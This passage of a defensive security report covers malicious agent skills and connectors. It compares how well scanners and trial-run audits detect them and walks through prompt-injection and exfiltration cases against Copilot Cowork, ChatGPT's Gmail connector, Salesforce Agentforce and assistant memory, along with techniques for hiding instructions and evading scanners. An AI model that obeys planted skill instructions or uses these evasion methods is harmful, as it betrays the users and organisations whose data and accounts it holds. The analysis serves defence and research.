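A high vulnerability rate still matters, because an attacker can exploit an honest author's mistake. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), independent reviewers examined 100 reported weaknesses in popular skills and confirmed 84, which they judged to be latent vulnerabilities rather than deliberate prompt injections. Even a real flaw may be impossible to exploit in practice, so *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts flaws confirmed in the code separately from those that testers exploited.

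Snyk describes a risky but not malicious skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI assistants. The skill instructed the assistant to check the site regularly for a new version and replace its own instructions with whatever it found. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, this would have let the site's operator take over the assistants of 1.5 million users. They didn't accuse the operator of doing so, but anyone who broke into the site could have done the same.

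A user's chance of installing something malicious depends on what people download, so none of these percentages measures it. Hundreds of fake skills with few users may do less harm than one that reaches a trending list. Popularity is only limited evidence that a skill is safe. In February 2026, Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but five months later the malicious Paperclip skills were trending there.

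## What checks before installation catch and miss

Popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe, so marketplaces and security companies also inspect the skill itself. In tests, the best checks now catch most malicious skills, but they still flag many harmless ones. Checks before installation also can't cover text that someone writes after the skill is installed.

### What each kind of check can see

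Pattern matching, the simplest check, searches a skill's files for items on a list, such as phrases from known attacks, commands that send data, and the names of files that usually hold passwords. It takes a few seconds. In the earlier example of an expenses skill that sends a copy of every receipt to an outside accountant, it would probably find the command that sends them. But many legitimate skills send data too, and a match doesn't show whether the accountant is real.

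Code analysis traces how data moves through a program. It can show that a script opens a receipt and passes the contents to a web request, even if many lines separate the two steps. It has little to examine if the skill contains no script, only plain-English instructions for the assistant to email the receipts.

A language model can read the instructions and code together and compare them with the skill's stated purpose. It might flag that an expenses skill has no reason to open the browser's saved passwords. But it relies on the files' contents, so a plausible explanation in them can mislead it.

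In a trial run, the tester installs the skill on an isolated computer with fake files and passwords, gives the assistant a task and records what happens. This shows what the skill does, but only with the tasks and files the tester chose. A skill that sends receipts only when it finds a company bank statement will seem harmless if the test computer doesn't have one.

A human reviewer can ask the finance department whether it uses that accountant, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider manual review of every skill infeasible at the rate marketplaces are growing. They recommend that marketplaces scan every submission automatically and have a person review those with critical findings before publication.

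### Scanners often disagree

By March 2026, several marketplaces displayed scan results beside their skills. *Context Matters* found large differences among these results. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it checked, the malware service VirusTotal flagged 36.2%, and a scanner from the network company Cisco flagged 16.7%. The three scanners used by skills.sh flagged between 3.8% and 13.8%.

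Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 got a warning from at least one scanner, 6,032 from only one, and 33 from all five. These counts don't show which scanner was right. The scanners look for different things, so a skill that only one flags may still be malicious.

The researchers suspected that many warnings were false alarms caused by examining skills in isolation. A skill that runs commands on remote servers may look alarming on its own but ordinary in a project for managing servers. They took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 model had flagged, and used a model to compare each skill with the documentation and code around it. After this comparison, 15 cases, or 0.5%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers then inspected 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign.

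The 0.5% figure probably understates how many of the flagged skills were malicious. A flagged skill counted as suspicious only if its repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a respectable repository, like the one AIR placed for its Instagram experiment, could pass. The extra context is still useful for sorting warnings and cost only about one cent per skill.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a test of a skill that offered to install updates. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had both flagged the skill, but the assistant started the installation without showing the user either warning or asking for confirmation. The installation failed only because the assistant lacked administrator rights on the test computer.

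### Asking a model whether a skill is safe

Schmotz and colleagues tested language models as judges in part of their SKILL-INJECT study. They showed each model a skill's instructions and scripts and asked whether it would recommend using the skill. They required a yes or no answer, even when the model was uncertain. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Judge | Clean skill | Planted instruction, authorised by a policy | Planted instruction, no policy |
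|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 98.5% | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.1% | 63.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 97.1% | 42.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.6% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.2% | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The judge models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of those with planted instructions. Opus 4.5 rejected more than 95% of these, although it followed 26.6% of context-dependent instructions when working as an assistant without a policy. The two experiments aren't exactly matched, but they suggest that a model is more careful when asked directly about safety than when it encounters the same instruction during a task.

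The judges did much worse when a company policy authorised the instruction. Under the policy, they should have recommended the skills, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rejected all of them. The policy made the most difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recommended 63.2% of the skills with it and 10.3% without it. Gemini also rejected about one clean skill in eight. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini accepted slightly more of the authorised skills, but it also let through more than a third of the planted instructions that no policy had authorised.

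One of Opus 4.5's explanations shows why the policy didn't help. The full policy for the backup example included the approved server's address, though the shorter version quoted in the body of the paper omits it. This address matched the one in the skill, and Opus 4.5 concluded that an attacker had written both. If ordinary software checked the address against an approved list, the model wouldn't have to decide whether the policy was genuine.

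The benchmark has only 23 distinct skills, so its results for clean skills give a rough estimate of how often these judges would reject clean skills in a marketplace.

### A scan of a million altered skills

PromptArmor's *1 Million Malicious Skills* reports a much larger test from July 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork comes with a skill that creates other skills and checks them, including with a security scan. PromptArmor collected 1,046,565 unique skills from six marketplaces and added a malicious passage to each. The passages came from 250 attacks in a benchmark Microsoft had published.

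The scan caught 10.7% of the added attacks. It missed every attack written as ordinary prose, because its text rules were written to match the wording of older attacks. Disguising the attacks reduced detection to 0.4%.

PromptArmor tested only the pattern matching and code analysis in Microsoft's procedure. The full procedure also includes trying the skill out, and the assistant may read the files itself, so it could catch more. PromptArmor left out the trial because a malicious skill may do its damage during it, which is a fair objection if the trial isn't isolated. The attacks also came from a benchmark for indirect injection, and some, such as adding a scam to the assistant's answer, may not be typical of malicious skills. PromptArmor sells skill assessments, so it benefits from showing that a free scan is inadequate.

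Its objection to using one skill to check another is that the assistant judging the malicious skill is usually the same assistant the skill was written to mislead. This objection applies regardless of the detection rate.

Before PromptArmor added anything, the scan flagged 3.8% of the skills, mostly because they sent data over the network or loaded images from other sites. An example can use 3.8% as the false alarm rate, though it isn't strictly one, because some of the flagged skills may have been malicious.

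Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, close to the lowest of the earlier prevalence estimates. At PromptArmor's rates, the scan would give these results:

- malicious skills caught: 160 × 10.7% ≈ 17
- malicious skills missed: 160 − 17 = 143
- harmless skills flagged: 99,840 × 3.8% ≈ 3,800

Only about one in 220 flagged skills would be malicious. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged skill would need more than 600 hours to find the 17 malicious ones. A user would learn almost nothing from a clean result, since 0.15% of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with 0.16% of all the skills scanned.

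These rates come from different samples. The 10.7% applies to attacks that PromptArmor added, the 3.8% applies to unaltered skills from six marketplaces, and the share of malicious skills comes from a study of two marketplaces. The calculation illustrates how a scan behaves when malicious skills are rare, but doesn't describe any actual marketplace.

### Testing what a skill does

Trial runs have given much better results, provided the tester first reads the skill to decide what to try. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) used a language model to identify the risky parts of a skill and write ordinary-looking tasks that would trigger them. Their system then prepared the files and fake passwords those tasks needed, ran the skill in an isolated copy of OpenClaw, and judged the skill from a record of the assistant's actions.

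In a test on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, the system caught 88% of the malicious ones and flagged 8% of the harmless ones. The best scanner that didn't run the skills caught 70% of the malicious skills and flagged 12% of the harmless ones. A version of that scanner with a language model caught 98% of the malicious skills but flagged 90% of the harmless ones.

Lan and Xiao also repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to get past scanners. After at most two rounds, two conventional scanners caught none of them, while the trial runs still caught 19 or 20. The comparison favours trial runs because the researchers chose the rewritten versions that best evaded the conventional scanners. An attacker who could see the results of the trial runs might evade them more often.

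In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) added a control to separate the skill's effects from the assistant's own behaviour. Their system runs each task with and without the skill, first on an ordinary test computer and then on one that also contains a decoy, such as a fake password file the task doesn't need. If the assistant opens the decoy only when the skill is present, the skill is the likely cause. A skill counts as unsafe only if it completes an action outside its stated purpose.

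One skill was described as asking for confirmation before deleting temporary files, and a model that read the package accepted that description. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without giving confirmation, and the skill deleted them anyway. This may have been careless programming rather than an attack, but a user would want to know either way.

SkillSentry caught 96.1% of harmful skills in one benchmark and 94.7% in another, and wrongly flagged 4.2% and 2.3% of the clean ones. When the researchers ran skills without first reading them to decide what to test, they caught only 8% and 4% of the harmful ones. Most hidden behaviour needs a particular file or situation to trigger it, and an arbitrary task rarely provides one.

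In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured what each kind of evidence contributes. They gave the same system of language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and ran Cisco's scanner on the same skills for comparison.

| Check | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the skill's files only | 54 | 21 |
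| Files and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and trial run | 63 | 5 |
| Files, pattern matches and trial run | 68 | 5 |
| Cisco's scanner without a language model | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |

The trial run made the largest difference. Pattern matches alone made the system flag skills so rarely that it missed almost two-thirds of the malicious ones, but they helped when it also had a record of the skill's behaviour. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less even because Truong-Le and colleagues ran that scanner with an 8-billion-parameter model and used a 122-billion-parameter model for their own system's final decision.

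Truong-Le and colleagues' trial run blocks dangerous actions and records that the skill requested them, so it can gather evidence without letting the attack succeed. Each attempt lasts at most five minutes, and the assistant chooses which permitted steps to try, so two runs of the same skill can produce different evidence. The researchers warn that a run with no malicious action isn't enough to call a skill benign.

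### Checking with a small model

Some companies can't send private skills to an outside AI service for checking. They can run a small model on their own computers, but it usually reasons less well about a large package. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the model a smaller job. Ordinary analysis software lists the sensitive actions in the package and where they occur. The model reads SKILL.md to work out what the skill should need to do, then judges whether the listed actions fit that purpose.

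A check that works out a skill's purpose and then uses a model to find actions that don't fit it caught 86.9% of malicious skills in one benchmark and 96.1% in another. It also flagged about 5% of the harmless skills in both. Checking a skill took less than 30 seconds on average. Without the step that works out the skill's purpose, detection in the second benchmark fell from 96.1% to 29.2%, because the model no longer had a standard for deciding which actions were out of place.

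The system did less well on the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed in real marketplaces. It caught 73.7% of them and flagged 4.8% of the harmless skills in the same test. Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 7.2% of the malicious skills. More than half of the 157 share one template, so these rates depend heavily on how each scanner handled that template.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. On the benchmark MalSkillBench, a checking skill called Skill Vetter flagged 3.9% of harmless skills in one of Li, Ying and colleagues' set-ups, and 51.1% when Ou and colleagues ran it with their small model. Although the set-ups also differed in other ways, buyers can't assume that a scanner's published results will hold with a different model.

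The next table applies the published rates to the same imaginary marketplace of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious.

| Check | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flagged skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scan, as tested by PromptArmor | 17 | 3,800 | 1 in 220 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, all evidence | 136 | 8,300 | 1 in 62 |
| Lan and Xiao | 141 | 8,000 | 1 in 58 |
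| Ou and colleagues, skills from real marketplaces | 118 | 4,800 | 1 in 42 |
| SkillSentry, first benchmark | 154 | 4,100 | 1 in 28 |

The newer methods would find most of the malicious skills, but a marketplace that automatically removed everything they flagged would also remove thousands of legitimate ones. Their results are better used to choose which skills a person should review. The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

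Time also limits these checks. SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill in an efficiency test, so checking 100,000 skills one after another would take about 138 days. A marketplace could run many checks at once, but would have to recheck each skill whenever it changed.

### When the text changes after the check

Every method above examines a skill at one moment, which is why AIR's Instagram skill could pass the scanners and change its behaviour later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, could load code or instructions from an outside address while running. This ability is a warning sign, but legitimate skills use it too. The researchers advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace.

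Someone else can also gain control of a skill's own files. *Context Matters* found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories, whose old names a stranger could have claimed. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and recommended that marketplaces distribute their own copies of skills. AIR reports that takeovers of this general kind affected 925 skills and 134,000 assistants.

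Version pinning is meant to keep a reviewed extension from changing. The marketplace or employer records an identifier for the version it has checked, and the assistant's software installs only that version. If someone alters the files, the identifier no longer matches. But pinning also delays legitimate updates, including security fixes, until someone approves the new version.

A publisher signs a package by using a secret key to attach a code to it. The user's software can then verify that the holder of that key released the package and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against impostors and tampering, but a malicious author can sign a malicious skill, and anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher. PromptArmor recommends versioning, signing and a security review before a skill reaches users.

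Pinning a skill or connector to a checked version does not protect against text from outside the package. A pinned skill can still fetch a web page that has changed since the check, and a pinned mail connector will still deliver a stranger's email. If a connector runs on its provider's server, pinning its tool descriptions would reveal changes to those descriptions but not to how the server handles data.

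Pinning can also fail for files inside the package. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes the same flaw in four coding assistants: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that it had installed that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. The new code ran without the user clicking on anything, and it had the user's access to files and company systems.

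The attacker first had to control the repository, either as the plugin's author or by taking it over, but pinning is supposed to help in those situations. AIR refers to millions of vulnerable assistants, which is an estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked. It reports that customers of its own marketplace weren't affected.

The remedy is for the assistant's software to compare the installed code with the pinned version and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes and Microsoft had not. Google didn't plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A more careful review of the plugin wouldn't have protected users, because the assistant didn't necessarily install the code that was reviewed.

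## How mail, files and customer records are taken

An attacker whose extension gets past these checks doesn't need the password to the user's mailbox, because the assistant is already logged in.

### Borrowed authority

When someone connects a mailbox to an assistant, the mail service issues a token, a code that the assistant's software sends with each request instead of a password. The token identifies the user's account and the actions the user has allowed, such as searching or sending. If a planted instruction makes the model search for messages about a merger, the mail service confirms that the token covers searching and returns the messages. The request doesn't record who wanted the search, so the service can't distinguish it from one the user asked for.

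Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into a working program. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected folder, where the company also kept its billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, gave its name as the destination, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

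The compiler's developers could have prevented this by checking whether the customer had permission to write to the file. The same check doesn't stop an attack through an assistant, because the user does have permission to search the mailbox. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point Research, part of a security company, uses the term "coerced insider" for an assistant that an attacker has manipulated into misusing its access.

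Attackers can sometimes take data without persuading the model. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any browser extension could make Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked but didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could fake one.

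Microsoft describes attackers who stole customer records without prompt injection, by abusing the access of apps connected to customer databases such as Salesforce. Some phoned employees and persuaded them to approve an app, while others compromised a supplier whose app the company already trusted. The attackers inherited the permissions of those users and apps, and their searches of customer records evaded the usual login checks. An AI assistant's connector has the same kind of standing access.

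### The three conditions for theft

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It can send information out.

The last condition covers more than email. When a mail or chat program displays an image from another website, it requests the image from an address that can contain stolen text. The site's owner can then read the text in the site's request log. Links work the same way once the user opens them, as in the PowerPoint demonstration.

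A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is the MCP server for GitHub, which could read public bug reports that an attacker might have written, read private code, and propose changes that exposed that code.

Users can also combine the conditions without noticing, by installing extensions one at a time. Suppose someone connects a folder of contracts that only colleagues can edit, later adds a skill that looks up company news on the web, and then adds a connector that posts to an outside messaging service. The folder supplies private data, the news skill brings in text written by strangers, and the messaging connector can send the data out. A reviewer who examined each extension on its own could reasonably approve all three.

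Willison says vendors usually fix reported thefts by blocking the route data takes out of their own products, but they can't do this for combinations that users assemble themselves. He also writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an assistant that meets all three conditions. "Easily" now overstates the danger for the strongest models, which resist most recognisable attacks. The conditions are more useful for judging what an attacker could steal if the model followed the malicious instructions, since they don't depend on how often it does.

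### A sales assistant with one untrusted skill

In a hypothetical attack, a salesperson's assistant has connectors for mail, files and the customer database, all from reputable companies. The salesperson adds a free marketplace skill that prepares briefings before client calls. Most of the skill is useful, but its author has planted an instruction for the assistant to compare the client with similar accounts and send the full comparison to a "formatting service".

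1. The salesperson asks for a briefing on tomorrow's call, and the assistant loads the skill.
2. The assistant looks up the client in the customer database. Following the planted paragraph, it also looks up contacts and deal sizes for dozens of other clients.
3. It opens contracts and price lists in the file store and searches the mailbox for recent negotiations.
4. It writes the briefing and emails the longer comparison to the attacker's address.
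5. The salesperson receives a good briefing.

Every service in this example receives a request that the salesperson could have made. If the product asked for approval before sending mail, the salesperson could stop the theft at step 4, but only if they recognised that something was wrong.

The table shows what each permission exposes and which of Willison's conditions it can meet.

| Permission | What it exposes | Condition it can meet |
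|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Negotiations, attachments, password-reset messages | Private data; untrusted text, because strangers can send mail |
| Send mail | Messages to anyone in the salesperson's name | Way out |
| Read files | Contracts, price lists and colleagues' shared documents | Private data; untrusted text, if outsiders share documents |
| Share files | Outside access to any file the salesperson can share | Way out |
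| Read customer records | Contacts, deal sizes and notes on every account the salesperson can open | Private data; untrusted text, if the database accepts entries from a web form |
| Edit customer records | Changes and deletions | Usually none, but it allows damage |
| Use the briefing skill | Nothing by itself | Untrusted text |

Removing any one condition stops the theft. Without access to the mailbox, files and customer records, the assistant could send the attacker only what the salesperson typed or pasted into the conversation. Without the planted paragraph or other text from the attacker, nothing would prompt it to collect the other clients' data. Without a way to send data out, it could still collect the data, but the attacker would never receive it.

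Each condition can be harder to remove than it looks. Uninstalling the skill stops this particular attack, but the mail connector still brings in text from strangers, and a connector that can both read and send mail meets all three conditions by itself. Turning off outgoing mail isn't enough if the assistant can still share files or display images from outside websites.

### Skill poisoning in Microsoft Copilot Cowork

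Copilot Cowork is an assistant in Microsoft 365 that works across a user's mail, Teams messages and files with that user's permissions. In 2026, security researchers demonstrated three ways to steal data through its skills, though there are no known victims.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that Willison (2026) discussed on 26 May. The user uploads a skill they found online, and five of its 81 lines are planted. Later, they ask Cowork to review what they worked on that week. According to the planted lines, a service can create previews of the documents for the recap. Cowork therefore collects download links for the files, places them in the addresses of images in a Teams message, and sends the message to the user. When the user opens it, Teams requests the images, which sends the links to the attacker's website. Anyone with a link can download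 the file without logging in.

Microsoft stated in its documentation that Cowork asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. In PromptArmor's tests, Cowork didn't ask when the recipient was the user. Displaying such a message sent data out, even though a message to oneself appears to stay private.

The attack worked in all five trials, though that is too few to estimate a precise success rate. The wording of the user's request didn't matter as long as Cowork used the skill. PromptArmor first let Cowork switch automatically between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cowork leaked more files when it selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, because that model searched more thoroughly for recent work. PromptArmor presented the problem as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and its account doesn't mention a fix.

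PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a skill that contained a malicious script. When the user asked Cowork to check a contract against a proposal, the script produced a genuine report but also contacted the attacker's server, although Cowork ran scripts in an isolated environment that was supposed to block such connections. The attacker could then send commands and receive the results, including Outlook messages, SharePoint files, chat history and data from connected plugins. Pressing the stop button didn't end the attack, because the script kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported this to Microsoft on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

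In this second attack, the model only had to run the script. The attacker could then use the connected services directly, so even a model that recognised suspicious requests for mail would have had no chance to refuse them.

The third demonstration altered a skill the user already had. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) summarises a conference talk by the security company Altered Security. The fictional victim, a chief financial officer, had a skill that summarised newsletters from her private Gmail account each morning. Cowork stored the skill in her work OneDrive. The attacker tricked her into granting access to her work account, opened the OneDrive folder and replaced the skill file.

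The next time she ran the skill, Cowork gave her the usual summary. It also searched her Gmail for personal information and saved what it found in OneDrive, where the attacker could read it. The file included her home address, a credit card number and temporary login details for a new job. The attacker, who already had access to her work files, used her assistant to reach a private mailbox they couldn't open themselves.

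Cowork didn't send anything to an outside address, which may be why its safeguards didn't intervene. Saving a file to the user's own storage met the third condition because the attacker already had access to that storage. According to Heil, the speaker said the attack had worked for about two months and had taken a lot of trial and error. Microsoft was introducing further data protection in Cowork at the time.

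### ChatGPT and a connected Gmail account

In September 2026, Check Point demonstrated how to steal Gmail data through ChatGPT. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways the planted instruction could reach the victim. The victim could paste in a prompt from someone else, open a shared conversation containing the instruction, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured. Of the three, a custom GPT is most like a malicious extension, because its author writes instructions that the user may never see.

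An ordinary message from the victim was then enough to trigger the attack. ChatGPT answered the message, but also fetched a hidden command from the attacker, read email through the victim's Gmail connection and passed the results to the attacker's ChatGPT session.

ChatGPT ran each account's code in a separate container with no direct internet access, but all the containers got software packages from the same internal service. Check Point found that one container could attach text to an item in that service and a container belonging to another account could read it. The attacker used this to deliver commands and collect stolen mail without an outside server.

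medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the victim's only clue was a label beside the answer, which appeared in the log after ChatGPT had read the data. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal service offline. The Gmail theft was a demonstration, but Check Point also traced a real compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to the same service.

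Researchers had already found other ways to get data out of ChatGPT. In September 2025, Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email made ChatGPT's research agent send information from a Gmail inbox to an outside server. Radware's later ZombieAgent attack evaded OpenAI's checks on web addresses by using only addresses the attacker had prepared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described another connection from the code environment to the internet, which a malicious custom GPT could use.

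OpenAI closed the route that Check Point used to steal Gmail data, but these repeated findings make it hard to be confident that a complex product has no other way to leak data. An employer's review of the permissions it has granted an assistant won't reveal connections that even the vendor hasn't noticed.

### Customer records in Salesforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's system for building assistants that work with customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a web form for potential customers, and a feature called Web-to-Lead copies each entry into the customer database.

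*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, an attack that Zenity Labs published on 24 September 2026. The researchers submitted a sales enquiry form containing hidden instructions. When an Agentforce assistant processed the enquiry as part of its normal work, it retrieved company names and deal sizes from other records. It then sent them out in requests to look up website names, which got past Salesforce's filter for untrusted links.

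The attacker didn't need a Salesforce login, and no employee had to click on anything or install a malicious extension. The researchers asked only for company names and deal sizes, but wrote that they could have requested anything the assistant's search tool could reach. Zenity Labs reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August. SalesBleed was a demonstration, and Poireault reports no thefts by criminals.

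Other researchers had already attacked Agentforce through the same type of form. In September 2025, the security company Noma published an attack called ForcedLeak, in which an employee triggered the theft by asking Agentforce to process a malicious enquiry. According to SecurityWeek, Salesforce still trusted a web domain whose registration had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and received the stolen data. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Capsule Security Emerges From Stealth to Secure AI Agents at Runtime* reported another attack through enquiry forms, called PipeLeak.

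Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak by recovering the expired domain and preventing Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. In a statement published in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the company called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". A year later, SalesBleed got around the address restriction, and Salesforce fixed that route too. Both fixes targeted how data could leave. The other two conditions are harder to remove because a sales assistant has to read enquiries from strangers and usually needs the customer records to answer them.

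### Harm without theft

An attacker who can't get data out may still be able to misuse the assistant's permission to act. SalesBleed also let the researchers post phishing messages to Slack through Agentforce, according to the Japanese news article *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). Employees may trust a message from their company's assistant more than an email from a stranger, so one successful injection could help an attacker steal passwords from people who never used the assistant.

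An assistant can do many other things in the user's name. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* lists sending email, declining meetings, editing documents and reorganising shared folders among Cowork's functions. In the sales example, a planted instruction could change a client's delivery address or delete notes about a complaint. The customer database would record the change as the salesperson's, and colleagues might act on the false record before anyone noticed.

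This kind of harm requires only untrusted text and permission to act. An assistant with no way to send data out could still delete every file it can edit, so Willison's conditions are not a complete safety test.

There is less evidence about altered and deleted records than about stolen data. *Trojan's Whisper* reports one tested case, in which project histories were deleted. In Willison's hypothetical example, an attacker sends an email telling an assistant to forward password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. Deleting the messages would hide the theft, and the attacker could use the reset links to take over accounts the assistant could not access.

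### Instructions saved to memory

Some assistants keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that the software adds to the context in later conversations. The notes might record that the user prefers short answers or works in sales. A note planted by an extension can remain in memory after the extension is removed, as can a line added to a file of standing instructions.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT, which could create and edit its own memories. The attacker put plausible instructions in a file and shared it with the victim, who then gave it to ChatGPT. The attacker aimed to gain a lasting foothold rather than steal data immediately.

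Attackers can also steal the memories an assistant has saved about a user. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to steal private information from users' memories and to make an attack persist. Someone who has never connected a mailbox may still have private data to steal, because the assistant has saved details from earlier conversations.

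Memory also makes it harder to judge which extensions are in use together. Suppose the salesperson tries an untrusted skill while the assistant has no connectors, and the skill gets an attacker's instruction saved to memory. The salesperson removes the skill and, a month later, connects the customer database. The assistant would then have both the attacker's instruction and access to private data, although the skill and the connector were never installed together.

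## Why users do not notice

In the earlier example, a salesperson received a good briefing while the assistant sent other clients' records to an attacker. To stop the theft, the salesperson would have had to see some sign of the extra step and recognise that it was wrong. Assistants often don't show such signs, and in experiments most people missed them even when they could have checked.

### What the user sees and what the model reads

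Someone choosing a skill typically sees a name, a short description and perhaps a star count or a clean scan result, while the model receives much more text. Connectors and approval prompts similarly show users less than the model receives.

| Situation | What the user typically sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Using a skill | The finished work | The full instructions, other files they refer to, and the output of scripts |
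| Adding a connector | A short listing and a consent screen | A description of every tool and its inputs |
| Approving an action | The tool's name, perhaps with a summary | Everything in the context, including text from strangers |
| Reading a skill on a web page | Formatted text | The raw file, including text that the page doesn't display |

Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* points out that the people installing skills are often ordinary employees, not developers. An accounts clerk who opens a skill's folder can read the English instructions but may not understand the script beside them.

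### Hidden text is rare

Some attackers exploit the difference between the displayed page and the raw file. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal judged 6,637 of them malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. People often use VirusTotal to check suspicious files, so these numbers don't show how common malicious skills are in marketplaces.

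Only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, hid the harmful instruction from a human reader. In 56 of them, a long run of blank lines pushed it far below the point where the file seemed to end. In 28, it was in a comment, which GitHub and marketplace pages don't display. The other six used invisible characters, either to spell out the instruction or to break up phrases that a scanner might search for.

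A skill for writing sales emails had 672 blank lines before its last line, which instructed the assistant to blind-copy every email, along with a research spreadsheet, to an outside address. Another skill looked up World Health Organization statistics, and its hidden line instructed the assistant to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. That attack stole nothing, but it would have misled anyone who relied on the figure.

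Instructions hidden in invisible characters work only if the model can interpret those characters. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates the technique on a real skill from OpenAI and lists Gemini, Claude and Grok among the models known to read such text. But attacks of this type failed every time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of tool descriptions.

VirusTotal describes its counts as lower bounds because it included a skill only when the flagged instruction was in the hidden part. Even if the true number of skills with hidden instructions were ten times as high, more than 85% of the malicious skills would have visible instructions. Users could find most of the hidden instructions by opening the raw file and scrolling to the end, and software can strip out invisible characters before anyone reads the file. Neither step helps with the other 6,547 skills, whose instructions were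 visible.

Users of those skills either didn't read the files or read them and saw nothing wrong. Attackers make harmful steps look routine, as in the earlier example of a backup to a "central server". They can also hide these steps in legitimate material. In February 2026, VirusTotal described a skill for checking betting odds that had more than 460 lines of working code, with the harmful step inside a function whose name suggested harmless preparation. A weather skill displayed a real forecast and then tried to give the attacker a way to log in to the computer. If that failed, the user would still see the forecast and no error message.

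Some malicious skills also instruct the assistant not to tell the user about the extra step. VirusTotal gives no count of these because words such as "silently" appear in legitimate skills too.

### What a description tells its user

Even a careful reader needs SKILL.md to explain what the skill does, but the file also has to instruct the model. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, May 2026) examined how well the files for 878 cybersecurity skills informed people deciding whether to use them. A program searched each file for headings and phrases that indicated four kinds of information.

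| Information in the file | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Inputs, tools or other requirements | 92.1% |
| What the skill produces | 63.0% |
| Limits on what it covers | 51.4% |
| An example task, sample or expected result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

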